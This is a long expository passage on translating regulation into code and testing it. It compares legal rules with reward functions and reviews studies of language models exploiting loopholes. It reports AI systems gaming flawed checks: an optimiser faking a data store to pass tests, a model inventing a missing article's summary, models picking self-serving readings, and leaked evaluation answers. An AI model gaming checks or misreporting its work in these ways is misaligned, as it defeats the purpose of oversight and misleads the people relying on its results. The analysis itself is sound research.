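Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore also compare rates of change. In one example, the tax rate rises from 12% to 22% at an income of $40,525, and the test uses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Between the lowest and middle incomes, each extra dollar of income should add 12 cents of tax. Between the lowest and highest, the average should be higher, and here it is 17.75 cents. A program that applies a flat rate fails the test because it gives the same figure for both intervals.

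That test still misses an error the team saw a model make, applying the highest applicable rate to the whole income. A program with this error charges $4,200 on $35,000 and $10,560 on $48,000. The tax rises by an average of about 49 cents per extra dollar, well above 12 cents, so the program passes. A limit on how fast tax can rise would catch the error if the test used incomes close to the threshold, where one extra dollar would add more than $4,000 to the bill. One of Bae's tests sets such a limit at 50 cents per dollar.

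The tests themselves can be faulty. Another formula in the paper is meant to reject flat rates within one tax bracket, but it only requires two rates to differ by less than 0.12. A flat-rate program passes because its two rates are equal. Running each test on a program with a known error, as well as on a correct one, would expose such faults.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues had an AI agent write the metamorphic tests and report failures to other agents to fix. On rules for retirement payments, the hardest of their six tasks, the worst of ten programs from the small model GPT-4o-mini using this system passed 45% of the checks. The worst from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone passed 9% and 15%. These models are now old. The system also had several other parts, so the figures don't show how much the metamorphic tests contributed.

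A metamorphic test also depends on an interpretation of the law. Bae used one that required companies under the Korean transitional provision to have lost their status by 2020, which is true only on the stricter reading of the disputed clause. The test flagged a function that Gemini had written from current law, and Gemini repaired it. Where the repair changed the answer, the disclosures agreed with the new version in 215 cases and the old one in 170. With the uncorrected labels, they had agreed with the old version more often. A team should therefore record the interpretation behind each test and separate tests that depend on a contested interpretation from those that hold under any reasonable one.

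### Translating back to prose

In a round-trip test, someone who hasn't seen the law turns the encoding back into ordinary language, and a lawyer compares the result with the provision. If the turbine program tests for `D >= 2`, the prose will read "a rotor diameter of 2 m or more". A lawyer who can't read code will notice that the law's wording is "more than 2 m". An exception the encoder forgot will also be missing from the prose.

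The method works less well when a model does the translating. A model that recognises the rule may restate the law instead of describing what the code does. It may also hide faults that affect how the code runs. For example, it would probably translate the mismatched names `discloses` and `shares` as the same English verb. Replacing the names in the code with neutral labels and supplying their definitions separately makes it harder for a model to recognise the rule.

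Even an accurate translation of the code back into prose may not show how the code handles missing facts. "Unless the turbine stands in the North Sea" could describe a program that prompts the user for a missing location or one that treats the turbine as being on land by default, so the lawyer also needs to see what the program does with a case that gives no location.

Vernie and Grabmair generate stories for lawyers that describe cases instead of code. To limit their number, the program groups disagreements between encodings by cause, takes the one with the fewest fixed facts from each group, and passes on at most 25 per provision. A team with only one encoding could adapt this by having a model describe a case on each side of every condition, along with the program's decision. A lawyer could then correct the decisions without reading any code.

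### When the expected verdict shapes the encoding

Test results can also guide repairs to the encoding, as in the tax programs. But it is circular to then use the same cases as evidence that the encoding is right.

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, built a system from 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator penalised a company. A model turns the relevant law and the facts of a case into logical formulas. A solver first checks that the legal formulas don't contradict each other. The system then adds the facts and the assumption that there is no penalty. Since the regulator did impose one, the solver should find a contradiction. If it doesn't, the system rewrites the formulas until it does.

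In the published example, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk capital, which put it in a band where the law requires corrective measures. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. Under the formulas, this is a violation, which matches the regulator's decision.

However, a formula that always penalizes every company would also pass both checks, because it is consistent with itself and always contradicts the assumption of no penalty. No case in the collection could expose it, since all 87 companies had received penalties. Like the turbine program that always answers "no duty", it would give the same answer whatever the facts. Human reviewers accepted 86.2% of the first versions of the formulas, which is better evidence of whether the translations are right than the automatic check.

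The task in a later experiment was to find what would have to change for each company to avoid a penalty. Hsia and colleagues had added contradictory conditions to 24 cases, so that no solution existed, and left 63 solvable. The solver was certain to score 100%, because its own results were the standard. The model on its own scored 33.3%, which is a real weakness, since always answering "solvable" would have been right 72% of the time.

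The insurer's case shows why the 100% doesn't establish that the solver's advice is legally correct. The solver proposed only one change, carrying out the improvement plan. Under the published formulas, an insurer in that band must also have taken two other measures (`person_removed` and `asset_approved`). The case description doesn't mention them, and the system lets the solver assign any value to a fact left unstated, so the solver could treat both as done without counting them as changes. An insurer that followed the advice without having taken those measures would still be in breach.

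Adding cases in which the regulator investigated and imposed no penalty would expose formulas that always find a violation. Setting some cases aside before any repairs begin, as Han and colleagues did, also helps. Bae's encoding needed a check of this kind because the law can be read as starting the grace period in either of two years, and Bae chose the earlier one after seeing that the disclosures supported it in 280 of 370 cases. This choice raised overall agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%. Bae then split the companies in half at random 1,000 times, each time making the choice on one half and testing it on the other. Every split led to the same choice, and agreement on the companies held back typically rose by 1.8 percentage points. The check can't rule out a mistake that companies in both halves share.

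The model must not have access to the expected answers either. Bae ran the first round of tests in the project's own folder, and 33 of the 78 logs contained the names of files used for the evaluation. Without being given any law, Gemini named the correct revenue ceiling every time in that round, compared with 60% of the time in an isolated folder. Bae discarded the first round. In a later German test, one response included working notes in which the model speculated about "the benchmark author's reference code" and wrote a fragment of what that code might look like.

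## Is regulation incomplete in the way a reward function is?

A faithful encoding gives the same decisions as the law, including any that defeat the law's purpose. A company can therefore translate a regulation perfectly and still harm the people the regulation is meant to protect. Similarly, AI developers train many systems to maximise a score computed by a reward function, and a system can earn a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

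### The boat that didn't finish the race

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the system scored 20% more on average than human players.

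The learning algorithm worked as intended, but the reward function gave the highest value to something other than winning the race. This fault is called reward misspecification. Exploiting it is called specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose, with or without an intention to cheat.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to rewards for intermediate steps. Such rewards make a task easier to learn but can change which strategy is best. One way to avoid this is to deduct as many points when the system moves backward as it gains when it moves forward, so that a full circle earns nothing. Regulations also reward intermediate steps, such as writing a risk management plan, and a company can write one without reducing the risk.

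### Why contracts and rewards leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, for reasons economists already know from contracts. A complete contract would set out the consequences of every action in every possible situation, which real contracts don't do. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

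*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) applies contract theory to legislation and concludes that laws are inevitably less complete than contracts, because they bind more people, cover more kinds of case and last longer. A legislature could write more complete rules for one company at a time, as American states once did when they created companies by special bill. But such laws give no guidance to anyone else and invite lobbying and corruption. Delaware banned creating companies this way in 1897.

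Most of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's reasons hold for public regulation too, though not equally well:

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function | In a regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties overlook some events | The designer overlooks side effects | Holds more strongly, given the range of cases |
| Cost of drafting | Covering every case costs too much | Engineering every case costs too much | Holds, since legislative time is scarce |
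| Some things resist specification | A court can't verify them | No known method can train for them | Holds, though inspectors can demand evidence |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to adjust the reward | Holds, but with limits on retroactive change |
| Planned completion by others | A court will fill the gaps | Someone else would have to supply the missing values | Holds strongly, since courts and regulators do this daily |
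| Strategic behaviour | One party hides what it knows | Designers may withhold information from the system on purpose | Holds, since companies often know their risks better than legislators do |

Of the reasons contracts are incomplete, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find strategic behaviour the hardest to apply to AI, because a machine doesn't bargain over its reward function. It applies easily to regulation, because companies have their own interests and can lobby for a gap or keep quiet about one. Contracts and laws also rely on others, such as courts, to fill their gaps, while a reward function has no court to do this.

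### The purpose gap and the translation gap

A regulation can fail as a specification in two ways. Its text may not require what the public wants from the law (the purpose gap), and the check that an organisation runs may not match the text (the translation gap).

A hypothetical factory releases 1,000 litres of waste water an hour, with 30 mg of a pollutant in each litre. The legislature wants at most 240 g of the pollutant to reach the river each day, so it limits the concentration to 10 mg per litre at all times, which gives 240 g a day if the volume stays the same. The company translates this limit into a check on one sample taken at noon each day. Treating the water lowers the concentration to 10 mg per litre and costs €10 an hour. Adding 2,000 litres of clean water an hour lowers the concentration by the same amount and costs €2 an hour. Software turns each method on or off by the hour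 to pass the check at the lowest cost.

| Strategy | Cost per day | Noon sample | Highest concentration | Pollutant per day | Check | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all day | €240 | 10 mg/l | 10 mg/l | 240 g | Passed | Obeyed | Achieved |
| Dilute for one hour around noon | €2 | 10 mg/l | 30 mg/l | 720 g | Passed | Broken | Defeated |
| Dilute all day | €48 | 10 mg/l | 10 mg/l | 720 g | Passed | Obeyed | Defeated |

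The software dilutes the water for one hour, which passes the check but breaks the text and defeats the purpose. The breach of the text comes from the translation gap. Suppose the company closes that gap completely with a sensor that measures every litre. The software then dilutes the water all day, because that is now the cheapest way to pass. The company obeys the text, but the river still receives 720 g a day. This failure comes from the purpose gap, and no improvement in translation can fix it, but the legislature could fix it by limiting the grams released per day.

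The purpose gap can also make a law too strict. A factory that treats its water to 5 mg per litre, except for one hour at 12 mg, releases only 127 g that day. It breaks the law even though it serves the law's purpose better than the law requires. An organisation therefore can't solve the problem by encoding the purpose instead of the text.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in software development. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the written requirements, and the model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. In one example, an AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. It produced a version about six times as fast that passed every correctness test without storing the data. The test values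 were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users put in, and real users' data aren't predictable. The factory's noon sample has the same flaw as the test values, because it represents the whole day only if noon is like the rest of it.

A formal proof can show that a program meets its written requirements under the assumed conditions, but not that the requirements or conditions are right. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that they are right in an open, changing world, except for tightly bounded tasks, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. That circuit has 65,536 possible input pairs, and one formula gives the right output for all of them. Even then, the guarantee covers only the sums and not, for example, the circuit's power consumption. The arithmetic on a tax form is almost as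 tightly bounded, unlike the purpose of the tax.

### The case for the analogy

Regulations and reward functions are both finite statements written in advance for situations nobody has seen yet. Both also apply to someone or something that can gain by satisfying the statement without achieving its aim.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's score. The features compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot keeps raising its score until the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the score, so the world would not have settled yet.

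Their example is a website whose total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four features can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. If the robot's score includes only revenue and engagement, and no feature can fall below zero, the robot raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The total is then about 14.1. A site that began with 1, 1, 7 and 7 had a total of 16, so the robot made it worse. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit, provided that a feature left out of the score can fall far enough.

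The theorems assume a fixed score, real trade-offs and relentless optimisation. Few companies optimise that hard against a legal limit, so the result describes a tendency rather than the usual outcome of regulation. But milder pressure can have a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where only some tasks are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. In compliance, a program can easily check whether a company reported a data breach within 72 hours, but not whether the report was useful. A team judged only on meeting the deadline has a reason to send an uninformative report on time.

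AI agents make incomplete checks riskier. According to Krentsel and colleagues, agents can try many versions against the same check and learn more from each failure about what will pass. Human developers often make up for an omission with common sense. Most would refuse to build a store that stores nothing, for example. Extra AI reviewers don't solve this if they work from the same incomplete documents. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents often earned a higher measured reward but a lower true one. If that holds for regulation, a better model may make fewer translation errors but also be better at exploiting the purpose gap. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports experiments in which models found loopholes in encoded rules.

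### How legal systems fill gaps

A legal text has institutions around it that a reward function lacks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it, knowing that the employer, a court or the neighbours would treat breaking it as wrong. In that sense, the contract includes an unwritten term against breaking the vase.

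Courts and regulators supply such terms after a law takes effect. Courts have to wait for somebody to bring a case, but regulators can monitor, investigate and intervene before serious harm occurs. A regulator who discovered the factory's dilution could change the limit. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal model, the robot can produce real gains, even under pessimistic assumptions, if the person resets its score at regular intervals in light of the current state of the world. Amending a law is slower than resetting a score, though, and the factory would probably keep what it saved before the change.

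Courts can also interpret a text by its purpose. A judge might hold that "waste water" means the water before anybody dilutes it, which would make the factory's cheap solution illegal. But courts can't always do this. In the late nineteenth century, some Germans connected their homes to the electricity supply without paying. Pistor and Xu describe how the highest court acquitted them because the law defined theft as taking an asset and the court did not regard electricity as one. Stretching the definition would have violated the principle that there is no punishment without law. The legislature added a separate offence in 1900. English and American courts, applying laws with much the same purpose, reached the opposite result by asking only whether somebody could appropriate the thing.

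Some laws contain a rule against avoidance itself. Under the EU's 2016 directive on corporate tax avoidance, member states must ignore arrangements that aren't genuine and whose main aims include a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the tax law. A similar rule for water pollution would cover dilution without naming it. Drafters of such a rule don't have to foresee each trick, but someone has to judge what the company was trying to do.

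Legislators may also leave a law vague on purpose. Pistor and Xu point out that lawmakers who trust their courts can describe a harmful outcome broadly instead of listing forbidden actions. New York did this when it made "theft of services" an offence, which covers both unpaid electricity and unpaid bus rides. AI designers can leave a reward function incomplete too, and plan to improve it later. Until a vague law is clarified, people can ask a lawyer or a regulator what it requires of them, but the program steering the boat had no similar way to check whether circling counted as racing.

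### What remains under a fixed check

These safeguards depend on people who can reconsider what a rule means. When a company replaces the text with a fixed automated check, they mostly stop influencing what its system does:

| Safeguard | What happens under a fixed check |
|---|---|
| Courts and regulators act after the event | They can still penalise the company, but the system follows the old check until somebody changes it |
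| Interpretation follows purpose | It stops at the reading the encoder chose |
| Anti-avoidance rules | They survive only as a question for a person |
| Deliberate vagueness | It becomes a number, or an input for a person to supply |

A fixed check therefore resembles a reward function much more than the regulation it came from does. The law's safeguards still apply, but they operate outside the program. The company remains liable for conduct that passed the company's own check, unless an authority has adopted the check as proof of compliance, as the Dutch decree does with certificates for turbine designs.

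Correction after the event also works poorly for automated systems. Pistor and Xu argue that courts alone aren't enough when an action can harm many people before anyone sues. Software that deploys its own changes can repeat a breach thousands of times before then.

A check also works more like a reward function when a system revises its work until the work passes, as in the repair loops of Code-as-Auditor. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some test inputs out of development. A hidden test that sampled the water at midnight would have exposed the one-hour dilution, but not the all-day dilution, which passes at every hour.

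### Law as a training reward

*Closing the Loop* proposes deliberately turning encoded law into a reward. A language model translates a statute into a formal language, and a small separate program, called the kernel, checks the result. An encoding gets no credit if it is not well formed, partial credit if it is well formed but fails tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples, and full credit if it also passes those tests. The model writes several encodings of each provision, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that score above the group's average.

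The paper calls this reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because the kernel never rewards an encoding that it can't certify. This is an advantage over human or AI graders, whom a model can learn to please. But the kernel certifies only that the results follow from the encoded rules, not that those rules match the law. An encoding that handles the worked examples correctly and other cases wrongly would still get the full reward, much as the key-value store passed its tests. In the paper's German filing deadline example, the kernel proves that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it. A program that added a year to every deadline would also satisfy this condition, so the tests would have to catch the error.

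*Closing the Loop* acknowledges this problem, which it calls the specification gap, and suggests narrowing it with more tests and with lawyers who compare the code with the statute paragraph by paragraph. Software can generate hundreds of thousands of test cases, but somebody still has to know the right answers. The paper also relies on the success of similar training in mathematics and reports no benchmark of its own. The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a competition gives the model a problem to prove, while in law the model has to write the statement of the rule itself, which is where most translation errors occur.

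For evaluative standards, the kernel can check only the structure of an argument, not its quality. One example is an American constitutional test with five factors, each marked as supporting, opposing or neutral, with a written justification. A model in training could learn to give plausible but poor reasons for all five, so the reward is easiest to game where the law is vaguest.

The paper predicts that precedent will shrink this area over time. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a "vehicle" because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. Later courts must then treat a motorised scooter with the same features as a vehicle, but they can still decide either way about an ambulance, which raises a new consideration. This is a fair account of how courts make standards more definite, but precedents can also be overturned. In a case the paper mentions in a footnote,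 an American appeals court followed an earlier ruling and held that a dredge was not a vessel. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that it was, so a program that encoded the settled answer in 2004 would have been wrong a year later.

### Models that interpret instead of checking

Another response is to give the model some of a court's flexibility. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models with judges. Both extend patterns from past material to new cases, and both need something more when several extensions fit. Caputo argues that rules in ordinary language can never settle every future case, and that broad principles leave too much open. For example, telling a model to be "just" gives little idea of what it will do. Caputo therefore suggests combining principles with decided cases. A model would generate difficult examples, people would debate them, and the agreed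 answers would guide later decisions. If people had decided that dilution doesn't count as cleaning, a model might recognise other tricks of the same kind. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out which versions would work.

The comparison with judges is weaker in compliance work because a court is independent of both parties, while a company's compliance model is controlled by the company it assesses. Patel and colleagues found that models favour companies more than ordinary people do, which makes this a practical concern. A model that is free to interpret a rule could also settle on a convenient reading. A fixed check at least prevents that once somebody has chosen the reading.

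*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should follow the law, but describes legal compliance as a lower bound, not a complete account of good behaviour. It also treats the choice between literal and purposive interpretation as a design decision. For the factory, that decision determines how much pollutant reaches the river. Software that applies the limit literally will dilute the water, while software that applies it according to its purpose may treat the water instead, even if a court would have allowed dilution. The second system costs the company €192 more per day, so the company has to decide in advance whether it wants that system.

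## What models do when rewarded for results under written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* measures what a language model does when it earns points for results under written rules. The researchers trained a model in 72 simulated settings and counted the loopholes it found, which allow specification gaming.

### The training loop

The team built 32 of the settings from real rules, such as those on insider share trading, drug patents and airline tickets. People had found loopholes in these rules that later amendments closed. The team removed the amendments from the text and used them as the answer key. For another 20 settings, GPT-5.1 wrote rules with a chosen type of loophole, and people checked the results. The last 20 move the same rules to imaginary worlds, such as a magical academy.

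The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. It received the rules, a role and a scoring scale, and had to score as high as possible. As an airline passenger, for example, it earned one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. Nothing in the instructions told it to look for loopholes. Training ran for ten rounds, each with five steps:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary language.
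2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates each plan. It matches the plan to a list of possible actions, works out their effects and adds up the points. The model in training never sees this list or the rules for the effects.
3. A plan that breaks a listed constraint earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the valid plans.
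4. Training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Gemini writes a new rule to close each loophole that worked, and the model sees it in the next round.

### How much training added

The team compared training with three ways of using the same model as released, each with the same budget of 60 plans per setting:

| Method | Historical loopholes found | Resulting strategies that matched a real amendment |
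|---|---|---|
| Write 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Write plans in rounds, with new rules after each | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combine and vary the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The model found 7.5 percentage points more loopholes with training than by writing 60 plans at once. If each setting had ten amendments, which fits the published percentages, the counts would be 196 and 172 out of 320, a difference of less than one loophole per setting. So most of the ability was there before this training began, and a company can't avoid the problem just by not training its own model. An ordinary model given a score to maximise and many attempts already finds most of the same loopholes.

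Training made a bigger difference when new rules kept closing the old loopholes. Under those conditions, the model as released found 42.81%, about 18 percentage points less than the trained one. The team also trained four other open models, which found 46% to 52%. The behaviour therefore isn't unique to Qwen, but the results don't show whether training caused it in the other four models, because the comparison doesn't include their scores from before training.

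The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when the team bluntly asked it to hack the system, but it almost never refused to maximise a score. When the same model was asked to review the loopholes the trained model had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Making the scoring penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

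### What happened when rules closed the loopholes

In five of the historical settings, the team extended training from 10 rounds to 100:

| Setting | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
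| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

According to the paper, the model kept finding loopholes throughout. In the drug patent and credit card settings, later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones but adopted the wording of the new rules. Many of those rules had blocked a visible source of points but not the mechanism itself, just as a ban on diluting waste water at noon would still allow it at other times.

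The table also suggests that the new rules had some effect. Three of the five best scores came in the first dozen or so rounds, and by the end only one of the six airline plans passed and none of the others did. It isn't clear whether an honest plan could still have passed. Rules that block every plan would stop the exploitation but be useless to a company that has to operate under them.

### Memory, the simulator and the judge

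The historical loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have reproduced them from its original training data. In the drug patent setting, it first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that only pending bills would close. The paper treats the last step as going beyond enacted law, but the bills are also public, so the model may have drawn on them too.

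The results from the imaginary worlds partly answer this objection. The trained model found 52.10% of the planted loopholes there, compared with 51.95% in the realistic settings, and it can't have remembered amendments to rules that never existed. But the types of loophole were familiar from research on institutions, and the team had made sure they could be discovered.

These settings give less support to the claim that training helps. Writing 60 plans at once did worse than training in the realistic settings, where it found 44.15%, but better in the imaginary worlds, where it found 60.60%. However, a model trained only on the historical settings did more than 15 points better on both invented groups than models trained on those groups directly. It also beat writing 60 plans at once in both groups, which suggests that it learned something general about finding loopholes. But the comparison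 uses the best of several saved versions of the model, which makes the gain look larger.

Gemini 3 Flash also strongly influenced the results, because it simulated the outcomes, wrote the new rules and decided which plans matched an amendment. The team compared 100 of its matching decisions with human labels, and 93 agreed. In three of the other seven, Gemini had credited a plan that did what the amendment *required*. It can also credit broad plans too easily. One airline plan got credit for nine of the ten amendments with a single paragraph of mostly general advice, such as booking early.

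Training might have taught the model to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. To test this, the team showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is only weak evidence against exploitation, because a model can learn to produce whatever earns points without learning to predict scores. The simulator also has no courts, so it rewards some plans that a judge would reject. The experiment is good evidence that a model rewarded for results produces plans of this kind, but it can't show how often they would work in practice.

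### Loopholes by the structure of the rule

To plan the invented settings, the team listed ten types of loophole according to the structure of the rule. Six of them are easy to recognise in compliance checks:

| Structure of the rule | What tends to happen | Example of a check with this structure |
|---|---|---|
| It counts units | People split or relabel the units | Number of staff who completed training |
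| It sets a sharp threshold | Conduct gathers just inside the limit | Maximum concentration of a pollutant |
| It rewards an end state | People reach the state without solving the problem | Share of complaints marked "closed" |
| It depends on a label | The label changes and nothing else does | Whether a system counts as high-risk |
| It observes a proxy | The proxy improves and the conduct doesn't | Whether a risk management plan exists |
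| It leaves a key term undefined | People choose the reading that suits them | Whether a measure is "appropriate" |

A reviewer can check a list of requirements against this table before running any search. Each of these structures is a reason to test what the easiest way to pass would look like, though none is a mistake in itself and many laws need thresholds and labels.

### Models asked to find tax loopholes

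In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked models for loopholes directly. For each of 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 plans by OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. It relies on a restriction that depends on whether a loss and its matching gain fall in the same tax year, but not on whether both go to the same people.

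Memorization probably explains little of this, because the public sources leave out the details that make the strategies work. Even slightly newer models, asked to fill in one missing step of a known strategy, matched the original step at most about half the time. But the researchers had already selected the relevant passages from a huge body of law, which is a large part of a tax adviser's work.

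The models were worse at recognising plans that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each strategy so that it no longer worked. Claude Sonnet 4 still called 20 of the 36 altered strategies viable, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14 and o3 for 12. Current models may do better, but anyone who uses a model to search for loopholes should expect false alarms and have an expert check the results.

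A search program can also look for loopholes in an encoding. For *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) encoded company and tax rules from several countries in Prolog. Their program tried different ways for a multinational to arrange its subsidiaries and patent licences. The researchers compared only arrangements that do the same business in the same countries, so profits after tax should have been roughly equal. Instead, the profits fell into distinct groups, and the most profitable group used two Dutch tax provisions at least about five times as often as any other group. This pattern matches a well-known avoidance scheme that multinationals used until about 2020. The researchers had picked the scheme as their test case and encoded the laws it depends on, so the result shows that the method can recover a known loophole but not that it can find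 an unknown one.

Ambiguous wording gives a model another way to reach its goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models invented tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". The models had to keep a client's tax low. Each rule came in two versions with the tax rates swapped, so a model that always used the same reading would sometimes leave the client with the higher tax. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most likely to switch to the reading that lowered the tax.

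This matters for translation because the dispute over the police exception in the AI Act is also about how conditions combine. If the input reveals which answer the company prefers, a model may pick the reading that produces it, and the finished encoding won't show why. It is safer to have the model encode the provision before giving it the company's facts or goals.

### Reasoning models and flawed checks

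The tax experiments gave the models a goal that conflicts with the purpose of the rules. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) instead tested models on ordinary office and programming tasks with a flawed measure of success. Five of the eight settings involved no programming. In one setting, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model could read the checking program. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read it, saw that it tested only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

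All the leading models the researchers tested gamed the measure at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 43% in non-programming settings and by 301% in programming settings. Part of the increase is probably due to greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

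Telling a model not to use a particular trick reduced but didn't eliminate gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. To give that instruction, a compliance team would have to know the trick in advance. The invented summary also suggests that a model lacking the facts for a document could make them up and pass a compliance check that tests only for paperwork.

### When a check becomes a target

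A check that is good enough for an audit can still fail as a target. Suppose that, of the plans people ordinarily write that pass a check, 98% serve its purpose and 2% defeat it. An auditor who looks at one passing plan will seldom be misled. But if a system independently produces 60 such plans, the chance that at least one defeats the purpose is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If that plan is the cheapest, as with dilution at the factory, a system that minimises cost will choose it. The 2% error rate then no longer describes the plans the company carries out, even though the check is the same.

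Clearer rules may add to this pressure. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which conduct is most profitable. When the rules were vague, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit. When the rules were precise enough for a computer to apply, the share was 41.1%, and a measure of harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Some of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions, such as that firms copy profitable strategies more readily when rules are easier to compute.

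The simulation is more useful for comparing remedies. Regularly updating the limit reduced harm only to 0.194 and left the clustering almost unchanged. A design that also measured harm directly and varied the audit margin at random reduced harm to 0.177 without raising the expected number of audits. Removing the measure of harm eliminated most of this gain, but removing the random margin eliminated very little of it. An organisation that uses a check as a target should therefore also measure the result the law is meant to achieve, such as the total pollutant reaching the river, even if the law doesn't require that measurement.

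### Searching for loopholes before adopting a check

The same methods can find weaknesses in a rule before anyone relies on it. Software companies already do something similar. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) describes how Microsoft began using a model checker, a program that applies mathematical logic to code, to catch faults in device drivers before releasing them. Fratrič and colleagues suggest that public bodies could run their kind of search on every new law, using several encodings where the law has several readings. They report that the main obstacle is translation, because the language models they tried weren't reliable enough at writing the formal rules.

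That obstacle matters less to a company testing its own encoding, because a search can reveal either a gap in the law or a mistake by the encoder, and the company needs to know about both. For the factory, the team could give a model the noon check and the cost of each treatment, then ask for the cheapest ways to pass. An engineer and a lawyer would compare each plan with the text and purpose of the law. If the model proposes the one-hour dilution, the team has to repair the check. If it proposes the all-day dilution, the company has to decide whether to forbid a method the law allows, and could report the gap to the regulator.

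After each repair, the team should repeat the search with the same mechanism described in different words, because many new rules in the 100-round experiment blocked only one version of a loophole. It should also confirm that a few honest plans still pass. A check may still be unsafe when the search finds nothing, since even the trained model missed almost 40% of the historical loopholes.

The results of such a search can also help people who want to exploit the rules. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find many apparently unrecorded weaknesses in German law. They published only those they believed would not cause serious harm if exploited. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published five of their 36 tax strategies and shared the full set with researchers at the US tax authority.

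## Deciding what to automate and who signs off

A company with 200 obligations gains little from a model's drafts if a lawyer redoes every one. Whoever is responsible for the result has to decide which drafts need only automatic checks and a quick reading, and which need a lawyer to work through the law.

### Three kinds of provision

The Australian government's shared website platform advises agencies, in GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code*, to start with prescriptive rules that have firm requirements and well-defined outcomes. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) found a similar divide in software projects. Models were generally reliable at well-defined decisions, such as classifying user requests, and less reliable when they had to combine several documents or write new ones. For regulation, this suggests three levels of treatment:

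| | Thresholds and explicit triggers | Layered exceptions | Evaluative standards |
|---|---|---|---|
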